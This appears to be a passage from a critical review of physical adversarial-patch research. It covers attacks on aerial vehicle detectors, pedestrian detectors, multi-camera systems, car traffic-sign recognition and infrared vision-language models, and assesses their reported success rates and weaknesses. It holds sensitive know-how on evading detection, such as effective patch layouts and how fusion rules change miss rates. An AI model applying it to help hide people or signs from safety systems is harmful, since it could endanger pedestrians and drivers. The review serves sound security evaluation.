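This is a calculation, not a test result. Real patches also don't disappear independently, since a person who turns round hides every patch on the chest at once. DorPatch still worked in digital tests when a mask hid some of its pieces, so an attacker can optimise for redundancy. However, Woo and Lee, Yan and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues did not test whether a printed set still works when one patch is lost.

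### One patch on a car, or several around it

In a paper published in May 2026, Woo and Lee attacked a version of YOLOv3 adapted to find vehicles from above. They knew the detector's weights and used a loss much like that of Thys and colleagues. They compared three layouts: one patch on the car's roof, three strips around the car, and two strips along its sides.

The digital tests measured average objectness reduction and mAP. Average objectness reduction is the mean of $(s-\hat s)/s$ over all detections, where $s$ is a detection's score without the patch and $\hat s$ is its score with the patch. The mAP on clean images was 56.2%.

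| Layout | Objectness reduction, random pattern | Objectness reduction, optimised | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One patch on the roof | 29.1% | 72.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips | 20.7% | 85.5% | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Two strips | 15.7% | 67.4% | 39.7% | 10.9% |

The three strips lowered objectness the most, while the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more than the strips did. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns rather than to covering the car. This is right for objectness, but most of the roof patch's effect on mAP needed no optimisation. A random pattern on the roof lowered mAP by 36 points, and optimising the pattern lowered it by only another 14.

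The layouts differ in area and in whether they cover the car, so the results can't isolate the effect of the number of patches. In print, the roof patch covers about 1.0 square metre, the three strips 1.9 and the two strips 1.3. The fall from 85.5% to 67.4% also doesn't measure the effect of losing a strip, because Woo and Lee treat the two strips as a separate layout with less area, not as a damaged set of three.

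The physical tests were scored by an objectness ratio, which is the average score in frames with the printed patch divided by the average score in frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the patch cut the detector's average confidence by three quarters. The next table gives the results for 5,225 frames of a side street, filmed from a height of about 40 m.

| Conditions | First car, roof | First car, three strips | Second car, roof | Second car, three strips |
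|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked in the sun | 0.251 | 0.429 | 0.285 | 0.748 |
| Parked in the shade | 0.255 | – | 0.197 | – |
| Moving | 0.343 | – | 0.286 | – |

The roof patch was almost exactly as effective in print as in the digital test, with its six ratios averaging 0.27, a reduction of 73%. The strips' reduction fell from 85.5% in the digital test to 57% on one car and 25% on the other. Woo and Lee's explanation is that strips work through the car's surroundings, so a small placement error or a change of viewpoint shifts them relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. This seems plausible, and it is a disadvantage of patches beside an object.

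The roof patch was much less consistent in the second location, a car park filmed by a drone from about 60 m (2,126 frames). The ratios there were 0.208, 0.509 and 0.746 for different cars and lighting, so the range of 0.197 to 0.343 in the paper's summary covers only the side street. The physical tests had no random patch for comparison, and in the digital test a random roof patch alone lowered objectness by 29%.

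It is also unclear where the figures for the physical tests come from. Woo and Lee describe the tests as their own, but the caption of their results table cites an earlier work. If the figures come from that work, the printed patches may not be the ones used in the digital tests, which could explain part of the difference in results.

They also added simulated rain, snow, fog and other weather effects to the training images, and concluded that this doesn't help, but that holds for only one of the paper's two measures. Adding the effects made all three layouts weaker by objectness but stronger by mAP, whether or not the test images had weather effects. On clear images, for example, it lowered the mAP with two strips from 10.9% to 5.5%.

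### The physical tests of two other recent attacks

Both April 2026 papers on attacking pedestrian and driving detectors claim that their attacks work in the physical world, but they give less detail to support this than they give for their digital results.

Yan and colleagues put a printed patch 24 cm square on a person and filmed from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with the person facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran each of the nine combinations 20 times and give the success rates only in a chart. They report stronger results at 1 and 1.5 m than at 0.5 m, with consistently high success from the front and "acceptable" success from the sides. With 20 trials per combination, an observed success rate of 80% would be compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 94%.

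The test distances are the bigger problem. Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, but a camera on a building or a car normally has to detect people much farther away. The results give little evidence of how patches perform at 20 or 50 m, where a car would need to detect a pedestrian. At 0.5 m, a camera with a 60-degree view captures a strip only 58 cm wide, which may not show enough of a person for a fair test.

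*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes two kinds of physical test. In the first, the researchers printed photographs that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This checks whether the pattern survives being printed and photographed, but the patch and the scene are on the same sheet of paper, so their relative position and lighting can't change. In the second, they put printed patches into real scenes with cars and people, outdoors and indoors.

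For both, the paper's results are example pictures. It claims consistently high success rates in the physical world but gives no rates, distances, angles or number of attempts. It also shows the patch on the backs and sides of trucks in CARLA, a driving simulator, where it shifted bounding boxes and created false ones. These examples have no success rates either, so the pictures show that the attack can work but not how often.

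### Video, tracking and other sensors

A camera captures many frames of a passing person, and a system may need to detect the person in only one of them to raise an alarm. If a patch hides its wearer in each frame with probability $p$, and frames are independent, it hides them in all $n$ frames with probability $p^n$. For $p=0.9$ and 30 frames, or about one second of video, the probability of staying hidden throughout is about 4%.

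Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real chance is higher, but the problem for the attacker remains. Niederhut's full-shirt pattern hid its wearer in 89% of about 200 frames, so the detector still found the wearer in about 22 frames within six seconds.

Tracking software usually makes hiding even harder, because it links detections over time and can keep following a person through a short gap. But a system that needs several detections in a row before it starts following someone is easier to evade. Woo and Lee mention an attack on tracking itself, PapMOT, which disrupts both the detections and the links that carry a person's identity from frame to frame.

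Other sensors help if the patch doesn't affect them. Lidar measures distances with laser light, and a flat printed pattern hardly changes the measured shape. Wei and colleagues list attacks on lidar, but these use lasers or 3D-printed objects. Infrared cameras offer less protection, because some patches work on both infrared and ordinary images.

The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the system combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose a patch makes the camera miss 80% of pedestrians, lidar misses 5%, and their errors are independent. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the system misses 4% of pedestrians. If both must detect a pedestrian before the system brakes, it misses 81%, slightly more than the camera alone.

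Human review has a similar weakness. A guard who checks only the images the detector has flagged never sees the frames in which it found nobody, so human review protects better against patches that create false objects than against patches that hide real ones. A guard who looks at the footage itself will see the person, and may well notice a garish square on their chest.

### Seven cameras on the same crowd

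A patch on someone's chest is invisible to a camera behind them, so several cameras should make hiding harder. Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fool the Hydra* using Wildtrack, a set of synchronised recordings from seven cameras of people in a courtyard. They added the patches digitally rather than printing them.

They attacked two detectors that combine the cameras before deciding where people are. MVDet runs a convolutional network on each image, projects the resulting features onto a shared map of the ground and finds people on that map. MVDeTr does the same but uses a transformer to combine the views. The measure, MODA (multiple object detection accuracy), is

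$$1-\frac{\text{missed people}+\text{false detections}}{\text{people present}}$$

The table shows the results when everyone carried a patch in all seven views.

| Patch | MVDet, MODA | MVDet, recall | MVDeTr, MODA | MVDeTr, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 93.2% | 0.903 | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, made for one camera | 0.783 | 82.6% | 0.903 | 92.9% |
| Naturalistic, made for one camera | 0.624 | 65.3% | 0.903 | 92.6% |
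| Made for MVDet with all cameras | 0.229 | 27.1% | 0.903 | 93.3% |

Patches made for one camera had almost no effect on MVDeTr. Tarchoun and colleagues call them ineffective against such detectors in general, but this understates the damage to MVDet, whose recall the naturalistic patch lowered by 28 points. (The identical MODA in every row for MVDeTr is odd, since recall changed slightly and false detections would have had to change by exactly the same amount.)

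A patch made for the combined system was far stronger. Tarchoun and colleagues ran MVDet on all seven images and updated the patch using the average of the gradients at every place it appeared. The resulting patch lowered MODA by 74%. It did not transfer to MVDeTr, so they designed a second attack with an extra loss that scatters the transformer's attention. This attack lowered MVDeTr's MODA by 63% and its recall by 46%.

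Combining cameras protected well against existing patches but poorly against an attacker who knew the system. Such an attacker needs a lot of information, including the detector's weights and how the cameras' views correspond to each other.

The attack would also require more than one patch per person. Tarchoun and colleagues divided the cameras into two groups facing each other, placed the patches in one camera's images in each group, and used geometry to transfer them to the other cameras' images. In a real courtyard, this would roughly correspond to everyone present wearing one patch on the front and another on the back. The results don't show whether a single wearer in an ordinary crowd would go undetected.

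### Traffic signs and cars on sale

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* comes closest to testing systems in use, because it attacked the sign recognition in cars that people can buy. The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations tested (6.67%), whereas the papers that introduced them had reported a 51.6% success rate. Thirty combinations are too few for a precise rate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

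One likely reason is a feature that the paper calls spatial memorisation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location, even if the camera no longer detects it. An attacker who wants to hide a speed limit sign must therefore prevent every detection during the approach. Over 50 independent frames, a patch that hides the sign in 95% of frames would hide it in all 50 only 8% of the time, and a patch that hides it in 99% of frames would do so 61% of the time.

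The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that doesn't exist, since one false detection may be enough. A fake that works in only 5% of frames has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent frames. The per-frame success rates common in research papers can therefore greatly overstate the danger of hiding attacks and understate that of creating attacks.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four car models doesn't have it and still resisted every attack. Another reason is probably that patches transfer poorly between vision models, and an attacker without access to the manufacturer's model has to optimise the patch on a different one. The low success rate is therefore good evidence about published attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who obtained the car's own vision model and optimised a patch for it.

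### Models that describe a scene in words

A vision-language model takes an image and text and can answer questions about the image or describe it. Hu and colleagues studied such models for infrared cameras, which record heat and so can detect people in the dark. They adapted existing models to infrared images, then looked for one universal patch that would disrupt the models' outputs, from labels to written answers.

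Their patch is a pattern of curved lines on a 5 by 5 grid. The attacker can see the list of features $z$ that the model computes from an image, but not the model's weights. From clean images of people, Hu and colleagues compute the average list $\mu$ and the main directions $U$ in which clean images differ from each other, for example because of pose or distance. For an attacked image with features $z'$, the search tries to increase

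$$r=\|(I-UU^\top)(z'-\mu)\|^2$$

The matrix $I-UU^\top$ removes the part of the change that ordinary variation between people could explain, so $r$ measures how far the image has moved from anything the model associates with a person. The attack therefore needs no target label or particular question. A second term in the loss changes which images the model treats as similar.

In digital tests on 300 images, the patch succeeded 94% of the time in stopping OpenAI's CLIP from labelling people correctly. It succeeded 62% of the time against OpenCLIP, 48% against EVA-CLIP and 34% against Meta-CLIP, three related models. Three older infrared patterns had success rates between 18% and 34%. The patch also affected six models that generate language. The quality of their descriptions fell by 15 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and their share of correct answers to questions fell by 16 to 23 percentage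 points, both as judged by GPT-5.

Hu and colleagues then filmed a person wearing the patch indoors and outdoors, for about 80 to 90 seconds each, and tested three frames per second. The attack succeeded in 70.76% of frames indoors, at distances of 6.2 to 11.0 m, and in 73.96% outdoors, at 7.8 to 12.6 m. These distances are much more realistic than those in the tests by Yan and colleagues. The classifier was apparently OpenAI's CLIP, the most vulnerable of the four, so the success rate fell about 20 points from the digital result, and the other models might have resisted the attack better. Neither rate has a matching figure for the same person without a patch, so it is unclear how many of the errors the model would have made anyway.

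A patch made on OpenAI's CLIP transferred unevenly to other models. It fooled OpenCLIP and EVA-CLIP on only about 14% of images, but it fooled Meta-CLIP on 51%. The patch made for Meta-CLIP itself fooled that model on only 34%, so the search had not found the best patch for it.

The evidence for vehicles is thin. On infrared images of road scenes, patches made on other sets of images fooled OpenAI's CLIP every time. They fooled the other three models 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the model and the images used to make the patch. These rates probably come from very few images, since one of them, 14.81%, matches 4 out of 27. The tests were digital, and the models were research versions that Hu and colleagues had adapted, not products. The tests show that a patch can make a model describe a person as something else, but they don't show how a car or robot relying on that description would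 act.

### Use outside research

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far on their own models, volunteers or vehicles. These studies do not examine malicious use of adversarial patches, so they can't show whether it has happened or how often.

A successful hiding attack would be difficult to recognise afterwards because the system's log would contain no detection, just as it would after an ordinary error. Someone would have to compare the log with the original footage to notice the pattern. Attackers also have simpler options. Covering a speed limit sign, for example, requires no knowledge of a car's vision model and works on every car that passes.
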